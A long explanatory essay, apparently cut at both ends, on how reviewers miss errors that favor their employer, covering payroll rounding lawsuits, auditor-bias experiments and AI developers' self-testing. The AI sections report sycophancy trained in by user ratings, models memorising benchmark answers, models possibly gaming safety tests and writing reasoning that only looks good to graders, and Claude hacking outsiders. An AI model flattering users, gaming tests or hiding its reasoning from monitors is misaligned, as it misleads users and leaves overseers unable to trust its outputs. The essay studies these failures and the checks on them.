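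Chaxel, Russo and Kerimi (2013), in *Preference-driven biases in decision makers’ information search and evaluation*, ran three studies of shoppers who leaned toward one product but hadn't yet chosen. The shoppers showed no tendency to look for information that supported their favorite, whether the product was cheap or expensive. According to the paper, it is well established that people search in a biased way after they have decided. A supervisor reviewing a finished timecard may be closer to someone who has already decided, since the software has supplied an answer.

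That suggests having reviewers work out their own answer before they see the proposed one. This remedy is plausible and easy to apply, but it made no detectable difference in an experiment with professional auditors.

### Auditors who believed their own estimates

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) recruited 139 auditors at one of the four largest US accounting firms. Nine later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases that the accounting rules didn't settle. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them as its auditor, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor considering buying a stake in it.

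The auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29 percent of the time, against 21 percent for the others. If the role made no difference, a gap that large would come up by chance about 4 percent of the time. It amounts to less than half an extra approval per auditor over the five cases, which is a small effect, but nobody's pay or job depended on the answers. A real client might have more influence. The auditors' own valuations leaned the same way, though Moore and colleagues don't count that difference as statistically significant. (The test statistic and p-value they print for it don't match, but the averages they report suggest that their caution was right.)

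The researchers then ran two experiments with members of the public, 112 in each, to find out what causes the bias. Half the participants bought or sold an invented company called E-Settle, and the other half advised them. After advising their clients, the advisers privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million.

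| Advisers' average private estimate | Worked for the buyer | Worked for the seller |
|---|---|---|
| First E-Settle experiment | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Second E-Settle experiment | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

The client never saw these estimates, and the advisers could only lose money by slanting them. They seem to have believed them.

In the first E-Settle experiment, some advisers got a fixed fee, some shared in their client's profit, and some could hope for future business from the client. These arrangements made no significant difference to the advisers' private estimates, but there were only about nine advisers in each combination of role and pay, too few to detect a moderate effect. The advisers in the second experiment all got a flat $9 and still leaned toward their clients, which is firmer evidence that a fixed fee doesn't prevent bias.

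A salaried payroll clerk doesn't keep the money saved when a worker isn't paid for a missed lunch, and UnitedHealth has offered to show that its physicians' pay didn't depend on how many requests they denied. Going by the E-Settle results, flat pay removes one reason to favor the employer but leaves the loyalty that comes with working for a side. The comparison isn't exact, because the advisers had just been arguing for their client, while most payroll clerks never have to argue for low wages.

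The advisers knew that their role had affected their estimates, but they underestimated how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' advisers guessed that it had lowered their estimates by about $0.6 million, and the sellers' advisers guessed that it had raised theirs by $1.1 million. Both groups' estimates were about $2.5 million away from the experts'. The advisers were also overconfident, since 57 percent bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure and only 25 percent were.

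In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without noticing. If they are right, asking reviewers whether they feel pressure to favor the employer won't reveal much.

Adding a second reviewer may not solve the problem either. Researchers gave 119 managers at two of the big accounting firms the same facts about a client. Some managers learned that the auditor who prepared the file had found the client's controller (its chief accountant) "extremely pleasant," while others learned that the auditor had found the controller arrogant and condescending. According to Bloomberg BNA's *Study Suggests Audit Reviews Can Absorb Biases of Auditors* (2015), this could lead to widely different recommendations, even though the managers averaged nine years of experience. Hoffman,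 one of the researchers, said in Accounting Today's *Audit Reviews Don’t Make Up for Personal Biases* that the managers hadn't simply adopted the preparer's recommendation, but had let the preparer's bias interfere with their own judgment. The experiment varied how much the preparer liked the controller, not who would gain, so it shows only that a bias can pass from one reviewer to the next.

### Choosing not to find out

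People can also avoid an inconvenient fact by not looking for it. Psychologists and economists study this by asking participants to choose between two options, one of which pays them slightly more. The options also pay a stranger, and participants can find out how much before choosing, usually for free. Some don't look and take the larger payment without knowing whether it leaves the stranger with less.

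*Ignorance by Choice* (2023) combines 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in experiments of this type. Forty percent of participants chose not to find out how their decision would affect the other person. People behaved altruistically 15.6 percentage points less often when they could stay ignorant than when the experimenters told them the consequences.

Some people may skip the information because they are in a hurry or don't care, but the researchers also found signs that people use ignorance as an excuse. Those who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to be generous than people who got the information automatically (Medical Xpress, 2023). Since looking doesn't by itself make anyone kinder than being told, the lookers were probably more generous to begin with. The people who didn't look would then include many who wanted to keep the money and still think of themselves as decent.

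Similarly, if an employer never compares its exact and rounded times, its payroll staff can go on assuming that the errors even out.

The experiments differ from the workplace in two ways that should have opposite effects on how much people check. Looking cost participants little or nothing, whereas an employer may decline to search its records just to save the expense. Participants also kept the gains themselves, whereas a payroll manager usually doesn't and so has less reason to avoid looking. A manager may still have a personal reason not to look, because reporting a large underpayment to the executives who approved the rule is unpleasant and could hurt the manager's career.

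### When reviewers just trust the software

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output whichever side it favors. The investigators in Michigan who agreed with the computer's averaged wages may have had this bias, and so may the staff who later missed errors that cost the state money. If a program's errors mostly favor the operator, the errors missed by reviewers who trust it will also mostly favor the operator, even if the reviewers don't care who gains.

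An experiment could separate automation bias from favoritism by planting equal numbers of errors that favor the employer and errors that cost it money, and randomly choosing which side hires the reviewer. In this invented example, the reviewer catches 30 percent of errors overall in every case. Each cell lists the figure for errors that favor the employer first.

| Why the reviewer misses errors | Hired by the employer | Hired by the workers |
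|---|---|---|
| Trusts the software | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| Goes easy on welcome results | 10% / 50% | 50% / 10% |
| Has a screen that flags only overtime | 10% / 50% | 10% / 50% |

Reviewers may miss errors because they trust the software, because they are loyal to whoever hired them, or because the screen makes some errors harder to see. The overall catch rate can't distinguish these causes. Researchers can identify the first by planting errors that favor the employer and errors that hurt it, since a reviewer who trusts the software will miss both kinds at similar rates. To separate the other two causes, they also have to vary who hires the reviewer. If the gap between the two catch rates reverses when the other side does the hiring, the cause is loyalty. If it stays the same, the cause is the screen, which an employer could fix with a software update.

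Two recent studies of people checking AI output did not vary who gained from the errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people corrected labels that an AI had suggested. They showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which saved them work. People who liked AI left more of its mistakes in place. Those who disliked it changed more labels, including some that were already right, but were more accurate overall.

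In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a human scientist worked with a team of AI agents in three experiments. The human caught 12 percent of the agents' errors in each of the first two and 26 percent in the third. These rates understate what the human could have caught alone, because the agents found many of the errors themselves. The human was most useful for noticing results that looked scientifically wrong. In one case, the human noticed that the measurements had drifted toward one type of crystal structure, which led the agents to find a bias in their data collection. Nobody on the team profited from the drift. The human might have been slower to question it if it had made the results look more impressive, but these experiments couldn't test that.

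The European Union's AI Act requires companies that build high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, and it requires organizations that use the systems to assign competent people to do it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that only the builders must make overseers aware of automation bias, although the organization using the system controls some causes of that bias, such as motivation and working conditions. A warning in the software doesn't give reviewers more time to check, and awareness also has limits, since the E-Settle advisers knew they were biased and still didn't correct for it properly.

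### Reputation, duty and fear of liability

Reviewers also have reasons to be strict about errors that help their employer. An overlooked underpayment can end in a class action, as it did at Providence, and a professional who signed off on it may lose a job or a license. Kunda (1990), reviewing research on motivated reasoning, argued that people who want to be accurate put in more effort and examine relevant information more carefully. The US code of ethics for accountants, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, requires accountants to be free of conflicts of interest and not to subordinate their judgment to others.

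The experiment with professional auditors offers some support for this view. The participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had closed after a conviction for obstructing justice, and several worried about how it would reflect on them. The title on the consent form was "Auditor independence and bias." They rejected the proposed accounting about three quarters of the time, whereas auditors at work approve the vast majority of accounts. The cases were deliberately borderline, so the rejections don't show how much of the strictness came from fear. The participants were still more lenient when they imagined that the company had hired them. Fear for their reputation may have made them stricter regardless of who they imagined had hired them, without removing the difference.

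The Gujarat trial gives a better idea of when such fears work. Auditors under the old system already risked losing their certification and filed false reports anyway, probably because they didn't expect anyone to check. Under the new system, reported pollution was higher from the start, a year before accuracy affected anyone's pay. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per plant than inventing the readings, but in the second year the best-paid auditors earned only 17,500 more per audit than the worst-paid. On those averages, an auditor would still have made more money by inventing the numbers and accepting the lowest rate. Many reported truthfully anyway. They no longer had to please the plant, and they presumably cared about keeping their certification, getting more assignments or doing the job properly.

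The $3 reward for accuracy in the E-Settle experiments had no such success. The reward was small, but the task was also different. An auditor in Gujarat could measure the particles coming out of a chimney, and a college could repeat the measurement. The advisers had to judge what a company was worth, and no instrument could show them how far off they were. Time rounding is more like the chimney measurement, because anyone with the exact clock times can redo the subtraction. Deciding whether a patient still needs a nursing facility is more like valuing E-Settle, and a reviewer who sincerely wants to be accurate may still lean toward the employer.

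## AI developers: model failures that make the product or its test results look better

The company that builds an AI model usually also tests it before release, and some faults make the results look better. A convenient failure is a fault in a model, or in how its developer tests it, that raises user engagement, a benchmark score or apparent safety. The developer is the operator here and gains from such a failure, at least for a while. A user may act on bad advice, or a customer may buy a product because of an inflated score, but these losses are harder to trace than a nurse's missing pay.

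### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

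OpenAI trains a model partly by scoring its responses and making it more likely to write ones like those that scored well. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

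OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behavior had good results, but none of its pre-release tests measured flattery. Its staff had been discussing that risk for a while, and its written principles for models discourage flattery. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and usage with other users'. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it, though OpenAI published no figures.

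Some expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. They worried about its tone and style, and none of them specifically reported flattery. OpenAI had to choose between their impression and the numbers, and it released the update because users had responded well. It later described this decision as "the wrong call."

The trial with users was a weak check because OpenAI had trained the model on the same kind of evidence. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably do well in a trial that counts them, whether its answers have improved or only become more agreeable. Michigan's fraud investigators had a similar problem when they checked the computer's wage averages by averaging the wages again.

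The testers noticed something, and the company overruled them. That was a mistake in hindsight, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI usually favors good news. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If that happened often, relying on the numbers may have been a reasonable policy. It would also help to know what OpenAI did when testers liked an update but the numbers were poor.

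The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and OpenAI's monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

Rounding at Providence, by contrast, went on for years. OpenAI's users could see the flattery in their own conversations, while a nurse who confirmed correct clock times couldn't see Kronos round them afterward. OpenAI also owed no back pay when it reversed the update, so admitting the error cost it less.

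Afterward, OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and would block a release over testers' concerns even when the user trials looked good. If it follows through, the testers will have the authority they lacked in April.

### Which benchmark errors get an audit?

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies widely used to compare their models. Each problem comes from a real bug report in a public software project. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests, and it solves the problem only if the fix passes all of them.

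The developer's score will be too low if the tests reject a correct fix and too high if they accept a faulty one. The second error favors the developer.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 percent), mostly tests that a correct fix could fail. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned.

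Those 82 problems are about 16 percent of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved honestly, no model could have honestly scored above 83.6 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9 percent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, mostly examined the opposite kind of error (METR, 2026). It had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a software project, review 296 AI-written fixes, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each fix. METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly, so their pay didn't depend on whether they accepted or rejected a fix.

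Maintainers can be picky or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 fixes by human programmers that the projects had adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that had passed the tests.

| | OpenAI's audit | METR's study |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 138 problems that o3 often failed | Mainly fixes that had passed |
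| Error it was likely to find | Correct answers marked wrong | Faulty answers marked right |
| Effect of that error on a developer's score | Lowers it | Raises it |
| Main result | Flaws in 59.4% of the problems | Maintainers would reject about half of the passing fixes |

An audit that looks for only one kind of error can make a score less accurate, even if every correction is right. Suppose a test marks 60 of a model's 100 answers as correct, but 12 of those are wrong, and 12 of the 40 marked as wrong are correct. The errors cancel, so the score of 60 is accurate. Auditors who check only the answers marked wrong will raise it to 72, and auditors who check only the answers marked correct will lower it to 48.

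METR's result needs some caution because, although some of the rejected fixes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, others just had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. The models also had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as human programmers usually do. METR doesn't claim that the models couldn't produce acceptable fixes. The newest model it tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now more than a year old.

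METR also checked for errors in the other direction, on a small scale. Its maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid one for only one problem, or 3.7 percent. With so small a sample, the true rate for problems like these could be as high as about 19 percent. The result is hard to compare with OpenAI's 59.4 percent because OpenAI chose problems that its model kept failing, which should include an unusual number of bad tests. OpenAI also counted a bad test whether or not any particular answer was correct, while METR asked whether a maintainer would accept a particular fix.

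OpenAI had an innocent reason to start its audit of SWE-bench Verified with failures, since it wanted to know why progress had slowed. But the benchmark's history gives some support to the suspicion that OpenAI looked for the errors that hurt its score and left the others to an outsider. OpenAI had created the benchmark in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 problems from an older one, whose flaws, OpenAI said, could make models look less capable than they were.

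OpenAI also reported a flaw that made scores too high. The bug reports and their solutions are public, so models may have seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. If all 31 solutions depended on such knowledge, they raised the model's score by 6.2 percentage points.

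OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for this kind of memory. Each could reproduce the official fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark and asked other developers to do the same. This was a concession, though it may not have put OpenAI at much of a disadvantage, because its competitors' models had the same problem.

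OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI reported that leading models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public problems had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. The audit drew on the models' attempts and on records of how they had failed.

### How training can compound uneven checking

In the earlier payroll example, one round of lopsided review left mostly errors that favored the employer. A developer trains and tests a model many times, so the same imbalance can recur.

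A simple example with invented catch rates illustrates the effect. An AI developer starts with 100 convenient failures and 100 inconvenient ones. In each round, reviewers find and fix 20 percent of the remaining convenient failures and 80 percent of the remaining inconvenient ones. After *n* rounds, 100 × 0.8ⁿ convenient failures and 100 × 0.2ⁿ inconvenient ones are left.

| Rounds of review | Convenient failures left | Inconvenient failures left | Convenient share |
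|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| 2 | 64 | 4 | 94% |
| 3 | 51.2 | 0.8 | 98% |

The total number of failures falls from 200 to 52, so the developer sees the model improve every round. But nearly all of the remaining failures make the product look good.

This calculation assumes that catch rates stay constant, every fix works and no new failures appear. It also assumes that reviewers get a fresh chance in each round to find what they missed before, but often they don't. OpenAI had no test for flattery, so running the same tests three times wouldn't have helped. If reviewers miss the same failures in every round, 80 convenient failures and 20 inconvenient ones remain no matter how many rounds there are.

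Training can leave more failures that favor the developer than repeated review alone would, because a failure that graders like can earn a high score and become more common. Suppose there are 100 such failures and reviewers remove 20 percent of them in each round. If training then makes the remaining failures 25 percent more frequent before the next round, the count returns to 100 each time. If training makes them 50 percent more frequent, the count rises to about 173 after three rounds of review and training.

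Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o update describes sycophancy in similar terms, as a model "tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators" without improving the answers. OpenAI's explanation, that users' thumbs-up ratings rewarded agreement, fits this description. But OpenAI made that diagnosis after the fact, and it doesn't report retraining the model without those ratings to see whether the flattery went away.

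The same thing could happen to safety tests. Developers publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it's hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to game those tests. Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs of trouble. If graders score that reasoning during training, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good without changing its behavior. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had exposed models' reasoning to this kind of pressure.

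Checks aimed at failures that favor the developer help somewhat. In the simple model, 51.2 of these failures remain, and one more round of checking that caught 80 percent of them would leave about 10.

### Anthropic's assessment of its own risk

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes reports on how dangerous its models are. It has an interest in reassuring findings, and it holds most of the evidence.

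*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed to a catastrophe. Anthropic published an internal review and an independent one by METR alongside it. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the company hadn't adequately supported this conclusion.

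Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low," according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic also listed reasons it might be wrong, including that models might have hidden abilities or might recognize tests more often than the company believed.

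In October, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. The reviewers gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and didn't think the report came close to confidently ruling out misalignment. As with Cigna's fast denials, a conclusion can be right even when the checking behind it is poor, but being right then gives little assurance about the next case. If the models become more capable, METR's main reason for agreeing will no longer apply.

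METR also studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This matters for safety because a company that uses AI to build better AI may have less time to find problems in each new model. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speedup as significant but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate there was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

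METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

Technically, 1.97 is less than two, and Anthropic could point to its view that the estimate was probably too high. METR's later work doesn't contradict the public statement either. Most of the METR team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They attributed roughly 80 percent of the increase to AI. If the contributions simply add, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.8. METR's estimate was very uncertain, and the team wouldn't have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

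Someone at Anthropic had recognized that the speedup might exceed two and had written it down, but the company didn't share this doubt with the public. As with the GPT-4o update, the internal warning didn't affect what the company did in public.

The understatement was partly inconvenient for Anthropic, because fast research makes the company look stronger to investors and customers, even though it makes the safety case look weaker. A company could therefore have a reason to overstate its speed in one document and understate it in another, which is one argument for having an outsider read both.

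The missing doubt mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a post quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed.

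Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied on X that he had reached many of the same conclusions, according to Brinsa. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought the size of the effect was hard to determine.

### When developers publish bad news

Much of the evidence against these companies comes from their own publications. OpenAI published the account of its mistaken release and the evidence that its benchmark scores were inflated. In December 2026 it published *How we measure alignment*, which explains the limitations of each method the company uses to test models' behavior.

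According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic's August report disclosed that the company had directly trained a model on misaligned behavior during a production run and had let unmonitored AI agents use sensitive resources. It also disclosed that Anthropic's reviewers had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the automated filters meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse. The gap favored the company because the protection looked more complete than it was.

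Anthropic's disclosure of the filter gap is better evidence of candor than OpenAI's account of the flattery. OpenAI had to say something because users had already seen the flattery, whereas Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about the gap. But outsiders cannot tell what share of such failures the companies disclose.

According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported in 2026 that they had slowed some training to improve safety. They did so after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, so these decisions show that the companies respond to visible failures, which may not be the ones that make the product or its test results look better.

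Anthropic's explanations of such incidents haven't always been so candid. In a letter to Congress, it said that cases in which Claude had hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and weren't evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed the letter could have been handled better. Amodei also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strong safeguards against biological misuse and a delay in releasing its Mythos model.

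### How independent is the outside evaluator?

Anthropic chose METR, much as plants in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old system, and decided what METR could see. The terms of this arrangement have changed quickly.

| METR's work in 2026 | Access | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
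| Research speed assessment, November | Internal data, scores for unreleased models, staff interviews | Could redact, and removed most of the best evidence |
| Embedded team, from October 15 | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto over METR's risk analysis |

Akinai (2026) reported for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun that the embedded team has six people, with company hardware and office space. Amodei had proposed in September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators this kind of access, and compared the evaluators to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees.

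Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives them, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

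METR can criticize a risk report but can't stop Anthropic from releasing a model, so the objection about authority is hard to answer. The worry about leniency has less support so far. In 2026, METR found Anthropic's arguments inadequate in February and October and disputed its account of the research speedup in November. But METR agreed that the risk was low, so a skeptic could still suspect that friendship made its overall verdict more lenient.

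Readers can't settle this by checking METR's work. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could say where a redaction mattered but couldn't reveal the redacted material, and it acknowledged that this left readers relying on its judgment "much more than would be ideal."

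McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the redacted material was commercially sensitive. That is plausible, since rivals could use a description of how a company sped up its research. Mowshowitz, who praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation, endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the company. Lawmakers could then compare METR's conclusions with the full evidence, possibly without competitors seeing it.

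## What exposed the errors, and which checks could have found them sooner

Outsiders learned of most of these errors because someone harmed by them complained, sued or talked to a journalist. In some cases, people inside the organization had noticed a problem earlier.

| Case | Who raised it first | How long it had run | Record that showed it | Did the operator's own reviewers find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
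| Saint Luke's, rounding | A former employee, by suing | At least 5 years | Exact and rounded clock times | No sign that they did |
| Providence, rounding | Possibly Providence, in an internal legal review | At least 2 years | Exact and rounded clock times | Perhaps; it stopped rounding before the lawsuit |
| Providence, second meal break | A manager, then a former employee who sued | Decades, by one executive's account | Clock times with no second break | A manager asked about adding the break; human resources kept the old schedule |
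| Levering, meal deductions | A federal investigator | At least 2 years | Interviews and later missed-lunch forms; settled before trial | No sign that they did |
| Michigan, fraud findings | Agency staff and claimants | Nearly 2 years | Case files, examined again | Some staff objected; investigators repeated many of the errors |
| Cigna, fast denials | A patient, then journalists | About 9 years | Internal counts of denials and review times, which show haste but not how many denials were wrong | One doctor looked again and upheld the denial |
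| OpenAI, flattery | Expert testers, vaguely, then users | 3 days | Users' conversations | Testers sensed a problem; the company released the update anyway |

The table omits Home Depot and See's Candy because their rounding overpaid their workforces, and Baptist Memorial because it won its case. The table also omits operators that caught an error early, since such cases rarely reach a court.

At OpenAI, at Michigan's agency and in the dispute over Providence's second breaks, someone inside had doubts but the organization carried on, so better detection alone might not have helped. In the rounding cases, by contrast, the payroll database contained the proof from the first day, but apparently nobody looked. Those cases lacked an audit trigger, an event or statistic that causes someone to examine a system's results. A lawsuit is a slow and expensive trigger, and several easy-to-compute statistics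 could have prompted the same examination.

### Counting gains against losses

One simple check is to compare the number of shifts on which rounding took time from the worker with the number on which it added time, leaving out shifts it didn't change. If the rounding rule favors neither side, the two numbers should be about equal.

At Providence, rounding took time from 40.1 percent of shifts and added time to 25.3 percent, so workers lost time in 61.3 percent of the shifts it changed (40.1 ÷ 65.4).

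A small sample could show such a gap by luck. If the rule is even and someone examines *n* changed shifts, the share that goes against workers should be 50 percent, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 0.5 ÷ √*n*. A cautious reviewer might wait for a result three standard errors from even, which luck alone would produce about once in 370 samples. Providence's share is 11.3 percentage points from even, so:

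3 × 0.5 ÷ √*n* = 0.113, which gives *n* ≈ 176

Rounding changed about 65 percent of shifts, so a reviewer would need some 270 shifts to get 176 changed ones. Twenty nurses working three shifts a week each would produce 270 shifts in about a month. The expected result for a sample of this size only just reaches three standard errors, so roughly half of such samples would fall below that threshold. With about 540 shifts, nine out of ten samples would reach it.

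The same count would have cleared Home Depot, where gains and losses were about equally common.

The calculation assumes that the shifts are independent, but shifts worked by the same person are not, because people have habits. If all 176 changed shifts came from one nurse who always arrives early, they would mostly reflect that nurse's habit and provide little evidence about the rule. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*, where *k* is the number of shifts per worker and *ρ* is the correlation between one worker's shifts. Suppose the 176 shifts come from eight nurses, 22 each, with a correlation of 0.2. The divisor is then 5.2, which makes the sample equivalent to about 34 independent shifts, and a 61.3 percent share would be about 1.3 standard errors from 50 percent.

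The remedy is to take one shift from each of 270 workers, on different dates, since a snowstorm can make everyone late at once.

An employer's software can total every shift in the database, so the employer doesn't need to sample. Small samples matter more to a union representative, a state inspector or a lawyer who has a few weeks of records and wants to know whether to ask for more.

### How many minutes, and whose

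A count doesn't measure the size of the errors. If rounding takes two minutes from each of 60 shifts and adds five minutes to each of 40, most of the errors reduce workers' pay, but the workers are paid for 80 extra minutes overall. A reviewer should therefore also calculate the mean net error, which is the average of paid time minus exact time.

At Saint Luke's, the average error was 38 seconds a shift in the hospital's favor. Assuming the error on a single shift typically varied by about four minutes, which is reasonable for that rule, that average would be three standard errors from zero after about 360 shifts. Detecting Home Depot's surplus of five seconds by the same test would take around 21,000 shifts.

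Repeating the comparison over longer periods also helps. *Bennett v. Providence Health & Services* (King County Superior Court, 2024) cites the employees' expert, who found that employees lost time to rounding in 65.1 percent of pay periods. The share of losses therefore rose with the length of the period, from about 61 percent for single shifts that rounding changed to 65 percent for pay periods and 70 percent for the whole class period. A rule that consistently favored the employer would produce this pattern, whereas under a neutral rule about half of the results would be losses over any period.

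Even when the average error is near zero, some workers can keep losing pay, so the employer should also total the error for each person. In a workforce of 13,387, the size of Home Depot's sample, about 18 people should be more than three standard deviations behind by chance, given the number of shifts each worked. If payroll staff find 200 such people and most of them work in two departments, something about those jobs is causing the loss.

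Courts disagree about whether to judge a timekeeping system by its overall effect or by its effect on individual employees. The judge in the Providence case wrote that the question was whether the system as a whole was neutral, so the named plaintiffs didn't need to have lost time themselves. Camp, however, could sue over an individual loss. An employer can check both effects to avoid guessing which one a court will consider.

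If rounding removes more paid time than it adds, the employer has reason to find out what employees do in the minutes after they clock in early, or to stop rounding. The imbalance alone doesn't prove that anyone was underpaid, because employees may spend those minutes getting coffee rather than working.

### When nobody files a report

These comparisons don't work for automatic meal deductions, since the clock never records the lunch. The employer can count exception reports instead.

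A nursing facility with 50 staff who each work 240 shifts a year would have 24,000 shifts over two years. If staff miss lunch on 10 percent of them, they miss 2,400 lunches. Even if they report only one in twenty, the facility should receive about 120 forms.

Suppose a ward receives no missed-lunch reports for 2,400 scheduled lunches. When something hasn't happened in *n* tries, a rule of thumb puts the highest plausible rate at 3 ÷ *n*, with 95 percent confidence. Here that means staff report fewer than one missed lunch for every 800 scheduled. Either almost nobody misses lunch, which the schedules should confirm, or the form isn't working. Managers of a busy ward should therefore see zero reports as a warning.

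Asking employees takes even less work. At Levering, five of the nineteen employees whom the investigator asked didn't know about the form. If those nineteen were typical, short conversations with ten randomly chosen employees would have had about a 95 percent chance (1 − (14/19)¹⁰) of finding at least one who didn't know about it.

In *Micone v. Levering Regional Health Care Center* (Eighth Circuit, 2025), Levering argued that it had explained the form at orientation and in training. Even if it did, that doesn't show that employees remembered the explanation. The court also noted that an employer can't delegate its duty to keep accurate records to its employees, so the employer remains responsible for the record even when workers use a form to help with it.

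Counting also requires entries with one clear meaning. Providence had marked thousands of employees in its personnel system with a "meal period variance." The mark could mean that someone had eaten on duty, had agreed to skip lunch or had waived a break. The judge gave it little weight because it couldn't show which employees had given up a second break.

### Rechecking decisions blind

Benefit findings and insurance denials involve judgment, so nobody can check them with arithmetic alone. The operator can have someone decide a random sample of cases again without seeing the original decisions. The sample has to include decisions that nobody disputed and decisions that cost the operator money.

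Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests, approves 8,800 and denies 1,200. Blind reviewers examine 200 of each.

| Invented example | Wrong in the sample of 200 | Share wrong | Estimated errors among all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denials | 26 | 13% | 156 |
| Approvals | 10 | 5% | 440 |

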